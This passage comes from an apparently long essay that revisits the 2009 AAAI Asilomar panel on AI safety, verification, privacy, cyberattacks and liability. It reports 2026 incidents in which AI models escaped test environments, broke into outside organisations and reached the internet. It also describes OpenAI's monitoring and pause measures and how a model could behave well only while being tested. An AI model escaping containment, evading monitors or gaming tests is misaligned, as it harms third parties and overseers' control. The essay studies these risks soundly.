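The mildest loss of control is a single system doing something its owners did not expect. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a construction robot ordered to fill a pothole. It fills the hole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. The mess is dangerous, but someone can switch the robot off and clear the road.

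People can also come to depend on automation. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, gave an example from 1991. New York's electric utilities could not meet demand, so the telephone company AT&T connected its own generators to the power grid. This caused an overload that cut off AT&T's power. By Gordon's account, the company's regional network failed, the trouble spread to other networks across the country, including air traffic control, and air travel stopped nationwide. The airlines could not fly without the network, so its failure could ground them even though no machine had disobeyed anyone.

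The most serious problem is AI systems that resist correction on a large scale. They would pursue goals their makers do not share, continue when told to stop, and be too powerful or too widespread for people to regain control. This is the scenario in films about robot uprisings and in more sober worries about machines far more intelligent than people.

The chairs doubted only this last possibility. They took for granted that automated systems would sometimes behave in costly and unforeseen ways, since one of the panel's groups discussed who would be liable. They also listed "a natural increase of reliance on automation" among the trends of the day.

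Dependence and resistance are harder to separate than this suggests. If a hospital or a power grid cannot run without an AI system, people may be unable to stop the system even though it does not resist. That would be a large-scale loss of control without a hostile machine, and the chairs did not discuss it.

### Research on a danger the panel doubted

Despite the doubt about losing control, the members had "a shared sense" that researchers should do more work on ways of "understanding and verifying" what complex computer systems might do. Support for this was broader than for further work on intelligence explosions, which only "some panelists" wanted.

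Verifying a system means showing, by proof or exhaustive checking, that it stays within stated limits in every case. This is stricter than testing, which covers only a sample of cases.

People can doubt a danger and still want research to guard against it, just as they insure their houses without expecting a fire. Suppose that a disaster would cost a thousand times as much as a research programme, and that the programme would remove a tenth of the risk. The research then pays for itself if the chance of disaster is above 1%. The panel's "low likelihood" could easily include a chance that high.

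The panel also had a simpler reason to support the research. The chairs wrote that its aim was "to minimize unexpected outcomes", which are common. Gordon mentions a control system designed to protect buildings from earthquakes. A checking program found an error in it that would have made the shaking worse. Catching such errors is useful even if people never lose control of machines, so the panel could consistently doubt that risk and support the research.

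It is less clear whether research on ordinary failures would also help against systems that resist correction. Testing might not, because a machine that can recognise a test could behave well until the test was over. A proof covers everything the system can do, so it would hold even for a machine that was trying to get round the rules. Verification, if anyone could carry it out on such a machine, would therefore be most useful in the case the panel thought unlikely.

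### Asimov's Laws as conditions on a plan

McAllester's group also reviewed efforts to write principles for the behaviour of autonomous systems. The chairs remarked that readers of Asimov might see some of this research as a formal version of his Laws of Robotics. They did not name any papers, but two panel members, Oren Etzioni and Diana Spears, had written some that fit the description. Etzioni had worked with Daniel Weld at the University of Washington, and Spears wrote as Diana Gordon when she was at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Weld and Etzioni's method extends planning techniques that McAllester helped to develop. These papers were very probably among the work the group had in mind.

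Asimov ranked his laws so that a robot must obey people unless obeying would harm a human being, and must protect itself unless doing so would break either of the other laws. Weld and Etzioni wanted to give software the same order of priorities. They considered scoring every possible state of the world by how good it was, but an agent might then have to examine every plan to find the best. Using a general logic of time to prove each action harmless would also take far too much computation. They settled for two simple kinds of rule, which they called dont-disturb and restore.

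Their main example is a software agent that has orders to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting a user's irreplaceable documents, which are LaTeX files (a format that scientists use for writing papers), without copying them to tape first. A dont-disturb rule prevents this:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and f stands for any file. The condition is that a copy of the file is on tape or the file still exists. If a file met this condition when the agent received its orders, it must still meet it after every action the agent takes.

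The agent does not have to fix existing violations. Weld and Etzioni give the example of a rule that keeps a user's files private. If one file is already public when the agent starts, the agent may leave it public, but it must not expose any others. Rules worded this way can never contradict one another, because an agent could always satisfy all of them by doing nothing.

The agent's planner, the part that chooses its actions, checks each action's effects against every rule before adding the action to its plan. If the action would break a rule, the planner can respond in four ways. The table shows how each would apply to deleting paper.tex, a document with no copy on tape.

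| Response | When it is possible | Deleting paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Not possible, because the file exists |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under a condition that the agent can prevent | Not possible, because deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | The agent can satisfy the rule in another way | Possible: copy the file to tape first |
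| Refuse | Always | Possible: look for other ways to free space |

If the agent cannot copy the file and finds no other way to free space, it must decline the order.

Restore rules are weaker than dont-disturb rules, which take priority over the user's orders. They cover things that the agent may change while it works, provided it puts them back. An agent searching compressed mail files for a message has to uncompress them, and a restore rule requires it to compress them again before it finishes. If the user's order conflicts with a restore rule, the agent follows the order.

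Weld and Etzioni's planner guarantees that its plans keep every dont-disturb rule, and the extra checking takes little time. It cannot quite guarantee tidiness, because it works out how to carry out the order before it works out how to clean up. It may therefore choose a method that leaves a permanent mess when another would have left none.

Even the stronger guarantee holds only if the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state, nothing else changes the world while it works, and each action has exactly the predicted effects. If the tape is faulty, or another user wipes it, the agent can check every rule correctly and still delete the last copy of somebody's thesis.

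The rules must also cover everything that matters. The rule in the example protects the existence of files but not their contents. An agent could free the space without breaking the rule by replacing paper.tex with an empty file of the same name, but the user would still lose the paper. Another rule could prevent this, but only if someone foresaw the problem.

Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right way to represent harm, and they ended with a list of open problems. One was that they had no efficient way to make an agent use as little as possible when an order legitimately required using things up. Another was the half of Asimov's First Law that forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. They considered applying the rules to other people's actions too, so that the agent would step in. But they expected users to find this extremely annoying, and worried that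 the agent might turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers.

### Checking again after an agent has learned

Weld and Etzioni's agent makes new plans, but it does not learn. Learning complicates verification because a proof about a system may no longer apply once the system changes. Gordon proposed checking the agent again after every step of learning. Most of her paper is about making these checks fast enough for an agent already in operation, and finding the kinds of learning that need no new check.

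Her example has three machines on another planet. A far rover collects samples and hands them to an intermediary rover, which takes them to a lander. The lander sends data to Earth. Each machine's plan is a finite-state automaton, a short list of states with rules for moving between them. The far rover is either collecting or delivering, the intermediary is either receiving or delivering, and the lander is transmitting, pausing or receiving. The three machines have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states.

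Gordon set two rules for them. The intermediary must never deliver while the lander is transmitting, and if the far rover has delivered something, the lander must eventually receive. She checked both with a model checker, a program that searches every state the machines can reach and either confirms that a rule holds or gives an example of how they could break it. Both rules held. Gordon pointed out that most readers could not have worked this out by looking at the plans, although there are only three and they are very small.

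Suppose the lander's transmitter then breaks and the lander learns to drop the transmit action from its plan. Gordon proved that the new plan doesn't need to be checked against the rules again. A plan permits a set of action sequences, and dropping an action can only make that set smaller. If every sequence in the original set obeys a rule, so does every sequence in the smaller set. The new plan must still permit some sequences, because a plan that permits none obeys every rule but is useless.

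Adding an action is different, because it may permit a new sequence that breaks a rule. Some changes are also safe for one kind of rule but not for another. If an agent learns to wait where it is instead of moving on, it cannot create a forbidden combination of actions in a plan that all the agents share. But the agent might wait for ever, which would break a rule that something must eventually happen.

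For changes that do need a new check, Gordon wrote programs that recheck only what the change could have affected. She tried them on three agents with 45 states each, which makes 91,125 joint states. After one kind of change, rechecking an "eventually" rule from scratch took 48 minutes on average. Her fastest shortcut took six millionths of a second, almost half a billion times faster. Half of its results were wrong, but all the errors were false alarms. Gordon thought this was tolerable because an agent could try a long series of changes in the time one full check would take.

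An agent that follows Gordon's procedure is safe after learning in the same conditional sense as Weld and Etzioni's. Its plan must accurately describe what the machines do, and someone must have stated the right rules. The word "eventually" in the second rule, for instance, sets no deadline, so the lander would obey that rule even if it received the sample a century later. Gordon listed deadlines and plans that involve chance among the things her method could not handle. She also wrote that a checking program cannot use a law as general as Asimov's until somebody turns it into specific rules, such as never deleting a user's file, and that much of this work remained to be done.

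### Horvitz's questions of 2014

Horvitz returned to the subject in the 2014 memo that set out the aims of his hundred-year study at Stanford, asking questions about it rather than expressing doubt as the panel had.

Under the heading "Safety and autonomy", Horvitz asked how people could specify and verify the safe behaviour of autonomous systems, and how they could ensure appropriate behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. He also asked whether a system could recognise that it did not know enough to act, and turn to a person for help. This last question addresses the weakest point of the earlier work, the assumption that the agent's information is complete and correct. Horvitz proposed combining theorem proving and program verification with decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. He added that progress would be relevant to concerns about losing control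 of intelligent machines, a connection the interim report only implies.

Horvitz gave loss of control its own heading. He described speculation about superintelligent systems that act against human wishes and threaten humanity, and that might emerge either slowly and insidiously or in a fast "singularity". He asked, "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?" He also asked how they might arise if so, what people could do in advance to make them less likely, and what research would help.

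This is more open than the interim report, where the chairs wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely. But Horvitz still thought of the concern partly as a state of mind. He wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and that studies could reduce them by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by guiding efforts to make those outcomes less likely. He did not mention that a study might justify more anxiety by finding that the danger was real and very hard to reduce.

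Horvitz also asked how anxiety about losing control, which some people considered premature or mistaken, might slow or stop important AI research. In 2026 the companies doing some of that research chose to slow it themselves.

### Large learned models and the incidents of 2026

The methods in the two Asimov papers do not carry over to the large AI models of 2026, and the conditions Gordon set out explain much of the difficulty. Her model checker needs a plan written out as a list of states, which a language model does not have. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can tell from them everything it might do.

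Searching all the possibilities is also infeasible. Gordon reported that one of the largest systems anyone had checked had 10^120 states, and checking it took special techniques that work only on some systems. A hundred-word message from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^470 forms, and an AI agent at work reads and writes far more than a hundred words. The two figures count different things, but they give a rough idea of the gap. Language models also usually choose their words partly by chance, which Gordon's method excludes. Training typically changes many of a model's numbers at once, so there is no obvious equivalent of dropping a single action and knowing that the rules still hold.

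Companies can still set exact rules for a model's surroundings, such as which computers it may reach, but some of these barriers failed in the summer of 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had on their own left a test environment and broken into three organisations' systems. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had disclosed similar incidents the week before.

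In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the two main reasons were an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold for longer.

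OpenAI listed three safeguards: monitoring to detect worrying behaviour, alignment work to make harmful actions less likely, and security measures to limit what a model can reach. None of them comes close to showing in advance that a system will stay within its limits. For monitoring, automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators. This takes roughly a fifth of the computing power needed to run the models being watched. When an alert is of the most serious kind, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

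OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. That may be the only way to keep up with those models. But people would then depend on AI to keep AI under control, so the dependence that the panel's chairs addressed only briefly would extend to the safeguards.

On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past the company's restrictions and reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for some purpose. The assumption was false because the restrictions had a gap. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause was to last until it had confirmed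 that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

A formal proof based on the same assumption would have failed in the same way. Weld and Etzioni's agent is safe only if its beliefs about the world are correct, and here the developers' beliefs were wrong. But better verification might have found the gap, because a rule that no traffic may reach the live internet is much easier to state and check than one that a model must never do harm.

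These incidents fall short of the large-scale loss of control that the panel doubted would happen. OpenAI was able to stop its training runs, and neither company reported a system that it could no longer shut down. But the incidents go beyond the example of the robot that leaves tar on the highway. In September the agent found a way through a barrier built to contain it, and in July the models reached organisations that had no part in the test. The incidents do not disprove the panel's view, but they make it less reassuring. The public knows only about incidents that the companies noticed and disclosed.

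Anthropic's chief executive has joined those who do not share this doubt. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) counted losing control of AI systems among the serious risks and called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

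In the November essay, Amodei wrote that the likelihood of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Looking inside a model is close to the "understanding" that the panel asked for in 2009. The panel's sentence on research does not cover holding a model back, which is a matter of company policy and law.

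Critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed Amodei's essay but thought its proposals fell far short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, probably under an agreement with China. Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely and that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland and his colleagues want a pause as soon as possible, because they do not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system.

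## Privacy, human–machine teamwork and criminal use

McAllester's group hoped to turn public attention from utopia and catastrophe to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Milind Tambe's group had the job of finding those challenges. It looked for "rough edges", the chairs' phrase for problems that arise where AI research touches society. It concentrated on privacy, teamwork between people and machines, and the use of AI by criminals and hostile governments.

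### Using AI to protect privacy

Machine learning usually threatens privacy, because it finds patterns in data that people did not know they were giving away. Tambe's group was interested in using AI to protect privacy instead. In AAAI's interim report, the chairs saw promise in "redoubling research" on such methods, and mentioned existing work that protected privacy while still letting companies personalise their services.

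The chairs gave no references, but Horvitz had recently co-written a paper on this problem. *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy and Personalization* (Krause and Horvitz, 2008) examines how much personal information a search engine should have about its user. The word "football" means one sport to most Americans and another to most Britons, so information about the searcher's country can improve the results. But enough facts of this kind can also identify the searcher.

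Krause and Horvitz noticed that the benefit and the risk grow in different ways. Each new fact tends to help less than the one before, since the search engine already has a fair idea of what the person wants. The risk of identification speeds up as facts accumulate. Learning a searcher's gender hardly matters if she could be any of a billion people, but it gives her away if the only other candidate is a man. They scored a set of facts A like this:

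F(A) = U(A) − λC(A)

U(A) is the benefit in bits, where one bit is as helpful as halving the number of equally likely web pages the searcher might want. C(A) is the loss of privacy, measured in the experiments as the average chance of identifying the right person from those facts. λ sets how heavily that chance counts against better results.

Suppose 32 people share a search engine and one of them types "football". Each fact in the table halves the number of people who fit. The first fact is worth 0.8 bits, and each later one is worth half as much as the one before. λ is 5, close to the value that Krause and Horvitz derived from a survey.

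| Latest fact learned | Total benefit (bits) | People who fit | Chance of naming the searcher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32 | 3.1% | −0.16 |
| Country | 0.80 | 16 | 6.3% | 0.49 |
| Has visited sports sites | 1.20 | 8 | 12.5% | 0.58 |
| Has made this search before | 1.40 | 4 | 25% | 0.15 |
| Is searching in working hours | 1.50 | 2 | 50% | −1.00 |
| Gender | 1.55 | 1 | 100% | −3.45 |

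The search engine should stop after two facts about the searcher. The third and last fact improves the results by only 0.05 bits but raises the chance of identifying the searcher from 50% to 100%. The best number of facts would fall to one if people minded being identified twice as much, and rise to three if they minded it a fifth as much.

Real cases are harder because there are too many combinations to try. Krause and Horvitz had 28 facts about each search, which can be combined into about 268 million sets. They used the two regularities, shrinking benefits and accelerating risks, to find a good set quickly. Under certain conditions, their method guarantees at least about a third of the best possible score.

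They tested it on 247,684 searches by 9,523 volunteers. The benefit levelled off at about 1.9 bits as they added more facts, and a set of eight facts achieved about 1.5 bits at little risk. A list of the broad topics a person had ever looked at, such as health, games or news, scored much worse, at −1.73. Although no single topic reveals much, the full list was often unique to one person.

In the survey, which drew 1,451 responses from within Microsoft, people were most reluctant to reveal whether they were at work when they searched, yet the chosen set of eight facts includes whether the search took place in working hours. That fact does little to identify anyone, so it counted as only a small loss of privacy by the measure used in the experiments. People evidently dislike some disclosures for other reasons, and the general version of the formula has a separate term for this.

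Panel member Tom Mitchell told The New York Times that he had gone to Asilomar optimistic about AI and thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He left wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about "the vast amounts of data collected about our personal lives".

The 2008 method suits a service that can work with a few vague facts, but many AI services of 2026 need more detail. An assistant that answers someone's email has to read names, dates and whole conversations, and the company running it normally knows whose account it is. The chance of identifying the user is then 100% from the start, so the formula can't protect their anonymity. The survey respondents had also answered on the understanding that the search engine would discard their information after a single search, which an assistant that remembers earlier conversations can't do.

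Krause and Horvitz mentioned another approach, keeping personal data on the user's own computer. This still works for AI models small enough to run on a phone, but the most capable models run in data centres, so the data has to go there.

For these services, the more pressing questions are what a company infers about its users, how long it keeps the results and who else can see them. Horvitz moved toward these questions in his 2014 memo, asking how to protect people from unwanted inferences about their health, beliefs, weaknesses and future actions, and whether light regulation could make companies disclose such inferences. The group was right that privacy would need much more work, but it expected AI research to provide the help, and much of the problem now is what companies are allowed to do with data they already hold.

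### Passing control between a person and a machine

The group advised giving computers "deeper competencies" at working with people, so that the person and the computer each do the parts of a task that suit them. For example, a computer can compare thousands of X-rays without getting tired, while a doctor can ask the patient what happened. This requires some way to decide who should be in charge at each moment and to hand over control smoothly.

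Horvitz had also worked on this with Paek, studying in *Complementary Computing* (2007) when an automated telephone system should pass a caller to a human receptionist. The best moment depends on how well the system is likely to cope and how busy the receptionists are. Suppose the system needs another 20 seconds to connect a caller and has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong person, which would add a minute. Staying with the system would then take an average of 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 seconds. Transferring the caller is better if a receptionist is free and needs 15 seconds, but not if there is a 40-second queue.

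Telephone calls are an easy case because waiting only annoys the caller. In his 2014 memo, Horvitz pointed to a much harder case, China Airlines flight 006.

On 19 February 1985 the Boeing 747 was flying on autopilot from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. With more thrust on the left, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. The autopilot countered by turning the control wheel left. It could not move the rudder, which a pilot would have used.

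According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the captain then left the autopilot on for 3 minutes and 40 seconds, although his training had recommended switching it off. For most of that time the wings stayed nearly level and the heading barely changed. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only obvious sign of trouble was the control wheel, which had turned about 23 degrees to the left. The captain, who was watching the airspeed, had no reason to have his hands on the wheel and did not regularly look at it.

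By the time the captain switched the autopilot off to lower the nose himself, the aircraft had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right. It rolled over and dived into cloud. The captain could no longer tell which way up he was, and the first officer thought their instruments had failed. They recovered only when they came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and could see the horizon. Of the 274 people on board, two were seriously injured.

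The NTSB blamed the captain for not watching his instruments and listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. It found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Such masking makes handovers difficult. The safe time to take over was at the beginning, but the autopilot's corrections kept the flight looking almost normal. By the time the captain had to take over, the aircraft was already out of balance and he had seconds to understand why.

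Tambe's group thought that machines should be able to explain their "reasoning, goals, and uncertainties", and flight 006 illustrates all three. The autopilot's goal was to hold the aircraft level and on course. It was turning the wheel to the left because the thrust was uneven, and it was close to the point where turning the wheel would no longer be enough. A simple early warning of this might have prevented the accident.

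More information would not have been enough, though. The instrument that shows whether the wings are level was working and sat beside the airspeed indicator, but the captain was slow to look at it and then could not make sense of it. An explanation helps only if it reaches people while they still have the time and attention to use it.

By 2026 people were handing over much bigger jobs than level flight to machines, including a good share of AI research. An OpenAI employee with 30 minutes to judge a serious alert about a model has more time than the captain had, but she too has to work out what a system has been doing while she was not watching and whether the signs of normal operation are genuine.

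AI systems have become better at explaining their reasoning than the panel could reasonably have expected, since a language model can describe its reasoning in ordinary sentences. But a fluent description can still omit what actually led to the answer. By contrast, the position of the control wheel on flight 006 was hard to notice, but it accurately showed what the autopilot was doing.

### The virus that learns about its victim

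The chairs also described a new kind of malicious software that would learn about a person or an organisation over a long period, from a growing number of sources, and then do something damaging, perhaps in secret. "To our knowledge, such efforts have not yet occurred," they wrote. They wanted researchers to start work on defences, including cryptography and intrusion detection, before any evidence of such attacks appeared.

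Members were more specific when they talked to other scientists and the press. *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009), a New Scientist article, described the panel's example of a smartphone virus that silently monitors the owner's messages, email, voice, diary and bank details, then impersonates the owner with little or no guidance from the thieves. Most of the researchers thought they could build one. Mitchell said of organised crime, "If we could do it, they could." The New York Times asked what a criminal could do with artificial speech that passes for human, or with AI that mines personal information from smartphones.

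Within two weeks, one newspaper reported the possibility as fact. Arlidge (2009) wrote in *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots*, an article for Times Online, that new AI viruses were already helping criminals to steal identities, and that criminals were working on viruses to copy the voices of phone owners. He said the conference had heard this. The chairs wrote the same month that they knew of no such case, and they are the better source because they organised the conference.

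Even so, their statement has to be read narrowly. Fourteen months before the Asilomar meeting, Reuters' *Russian Bot Stalks Chat-Room Women* (2007) described CyberLover, a program that a Russian website advertised as able to simulate flirting in chatrooms. The NZ Herald version says the sellers claimed it could chat up ten women at once and persuade them to give their phone numbers. PC Tools, an Australian security firm, warned that fraudsters could use it to collect personal details. The sellers denied that this was its purpose, but the Washington State Office of the Attorney General repeated the warning to the public.

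The evidence of a crime is thin, consisting of a seller's boast and a warning from a company that sold protection, with no known victim. A program that flirts with ten strangers is also very different from one that studies a single person for months. The chairs could fairly say that what they had in mind had not happened, though a website was already advertising a cruder version of it.

Other researchers soon described something closer to the panel's scenario. *Stealing Reality* (2010) examined the threat of malware that steals information about people's relationships and habits. Patterns of communication, combined with other data from a phone, can reveal the owner's age, occupation and personality. The paper argues that this would be far more dangerous than other attacks, partly because a victim can't replace her friends the way she can replace a stolen bank card.

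### AI-assisted attacks by late 2026

Such efforts have since occurred. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported cyberattacks since January 2023 in which published sources state, or give some reason to suspect, that the attackers used AI.

| Year | Published reports | Reports in which AI did attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
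| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

In most of these cases AI only assisted a human attacker. It ran 25 of the attacks on its own and another 67 with some human direction. The compilers graded 146 cases as confirmed and 33 as suspected, and only 57 had reports from two or more independent publishers. The rise partly reflects growing interest in the subject, since the database only includes cases that people noticed and wrote up. But the share of reports in which AI carried out the attack itself went from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026, which more publicity alone would not obviously cause.

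In November 2026 Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). The same month, India's computer emergency response team warned of AI-assisted attacks that abused trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). Microsoft linked an AI attack tool to a break-in at an internet provider, where the intruders reached subscribers' records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

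In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were using AI-generated voice messages to impersonate senior American officials, win people's trust and then get into their accounts.

The panel therefore foresaw criminal AI, and it was right to ask for defences early. It was less accurate about what the attacks would be like, because it imagined a patient, secretive virus that focused on people. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the tools Google studied give up stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) adds that one of them attacked flaws that already had fixes, so organisations that had installed the updates were presumably safe from it. These tools are dangerous mainly because they are quick and need little or no human effort.

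This comparison is limited because a noisy attack is much more likely to end up in a database than one that successfully hides. If somebody had built the slow, stealthy malware imagined in 2009 and it worked well, the public record might look the same as it does now.

### The missing subject of jobs

The interim report does not mention jobs, although the panel members had discussed them. According to The New York Times, they saw legitimate concern that technology would destroy a widening range of jobs, and they discussed self-driving cars, software assistants and household robots as possible threats to employment. In his brief on AAAI's page, Horvitz had also asked the panel to consider "socioeconomic" issues.

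The chairs did not explain the omission. It may be partly due to limited space, since they described their text as a summary of "several findings". The subject also fits poorly with the other recommendations from Tambe's group. AI researchers can design a search engine that needs less personal data or a program that detects intruders, but they have no comparable invention to help a driver who loses his job. A group looking for problems its own field could work on might easily have passed over one that is mostly for economists and governments to address.

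Horvitz gave economics its own heading in 2014, asking how automation would change the distribution and nature of work. When he summarised the panel's findings in 2016, he again left out jobs and listed them under the later Stanford study. That study predicted that AI would replace tasks before whole jobs. In the longer run, according to the study, many people might be unable to earn the living they wanted from their labour, and it was "not too soon" to debate how to share the wealth AI produced.

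### Actionable problems and radical outcomes

Thomas Dietterich described the panel's priorities mildly, telling New Scientist that "perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries". The chairs distinguished more sharply between radical outcomes and actionable, shorter-term challenges. That distinction conflates how soon a problem will arrive, how bad it could get and whether anyone can do something about it, which are separate questions. The panel itself wanted research on verifying what complex systems might do, so it evidently thought that people could act on some of the more distant worries.

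Most of the near-term subjects also have a radical version. Thieves could use an AI system that breaks into computers without human help, but the same ability could let the system escape from its developers. The break-ins by Anthropic's models in July 2026 involved no criminal. Defences against one danger should help against the other. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, replied to the panel when a book reprinted AAAI's interim report in 2012. He worried about malicious use of machines as intelligent as people, and he saw keeping such technology from "adversarial entities" as part of preparing for a radical breakthrough.

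Privacy is mainly, but not entirely, a near-term concern. In 2014 Horvitz asked what would happen to democracy and freedom of thought if people trained systems to secretly change others' beliefs and votes. Such systems would work better if they knew more about each voter. Job loss also raises both kinds of concern, since it is a familiar problem when one occupation shrinks but a radical one if most people can no longer earn a living from their work.

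The overlap is clearest in teamwork. The captain of flight 006 lost control of a machine because he did not know what it was doing until too late, and people might lose control of a much more capable machine in the same way. Vinge, who had predicted the end of the human era, replied to the panel in the same book as Arel. He especially agreed with the chairs about better tools for collaboration, and thought that these and continued discussion of the issues were the most important ways to ensure a good outcome.

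## Liability, weapons and machines that show feelings

David Waltz's group, the third of the panel's focus groups, dealt with ethical and legal questions. AAAI's interim report describes the group's work in one paragraph, which lists topics but no conclusions. Members considered who would be liable for "costly, unforeseen behaviors" of autonomous systems, and whether existing law would be adequate once machines made or advised on decisions in areas such as medical treatment and weapons targeting. They also discussed how people would respond to machines that appeared to have feelings. They wanted more research on all these topics.

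### A medical adviser that learns its error after the sale

Two branches of law cover most accidents of the kind the group had in mind. In a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that somebody owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused her injury. In a product liability claim, she has to show that a defect in a product injured her, but not that the maker was careless.

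Suppose a European hospital buys a program in 2027 that recommends doses of a blood-thinning drug. The program works well at first, and it keeps adjusting its recommendations to the hospital's results. Frail patients there do well on high doses because nurses test their blood every day and intervene at the first sign of a problem. The program has no data on the nurses' work, so it learns to treat high doses as safe for frail patients. A year after the sale, it recommends a high dose for a frail woman who is going home, where nobody will test her blood. Her doctor accepts the recommendation, and she has a serious bleed.

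She could sue the doctor for negligence, but if the dose was only a little high and the program had a good record, accepting the advice may have been reasonable. Her claim against the company depends on what it should have foreseen. American judges sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 rule of thumb that it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose regular checks on the program's new advice would cost $200,000 a year and catch an error capable of doing $10 million of harm. If the chance of such an error is 1% a year, the expected harm is $100,000, and the company can reasonably skip the checks. If the chance is 5%, the expected harm is $500,000, and skipping them would be careless.

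Negligence law judges a company by the chance of harm that a careful company would have estimated beforehand. It is therefore least useful to victims when a machine's behaviour was unforeseen, which was the case that interested the panel.

Product liability does not require proof of carelessness, but it used to have a gap. Under European rules dating from 1985, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the sale. The maker of the dosing program could have used this defence, because the program was sound when the hospital bought it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) closes most of this gap for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It defines software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning. A maker cannot use the old defence if the defect comes from software it still controls,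 and a maker that can send out updates has that control. Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025), a law firm's guide, also concludes that makers remain liable if a product develops harmful behaviour after the sale.

The patient would still have to prove the defect, which is difficult when hardly anyone can tell how a program reached its advice. Under the directive, the court can make the company disclose relevant evidence if her claim is plausible. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the company proves otherwise.

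The table shows how her claims against the company would change with the facts.

| Change to the case | Negligence | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The company took every reasonable precaution | Fails | Can succeed |
| The company can no longer update the program | Harder to win | Harder to win, because the error arose outside the company's control |
| Nobody could have discovered the error with the science of the time | Fails | Usually fails, if the company can prove this |
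| The doctor was careless too | Can succeed, perhaps for a smaller sum | Can succeed in full |
| The patient lost money but suffered no injury | Depends on national law | Fails |

The defence in the third row would probably not protect the company here, because medical statisticians have long known that the care that comes with a treatment can make it look safe. It might work better for the maker of a large language model whose errors nobody in the field can explain, which would make the law most lenient towards the systems that people understand least.

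The last row matters for AI agents that spend their users' money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive would not help them.

It would also have done little for the organisations that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into in the summer of 2026. Only people can claim under it, not companies, and a developer could argue that a model under test was never on the market. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to cover testing and development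 as well. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," she said. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the Act works mainly through duties and fines, and the fines do not compensate victims.

American law is less uniform. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen it. U.S. senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Europe has largely answered the panel's question for people injured by a commercial product, even if the product learned the faulty behavior after release. Both Europe and the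 United States are still debating who should pay when a model does damage during testing.

### Advising and deciding

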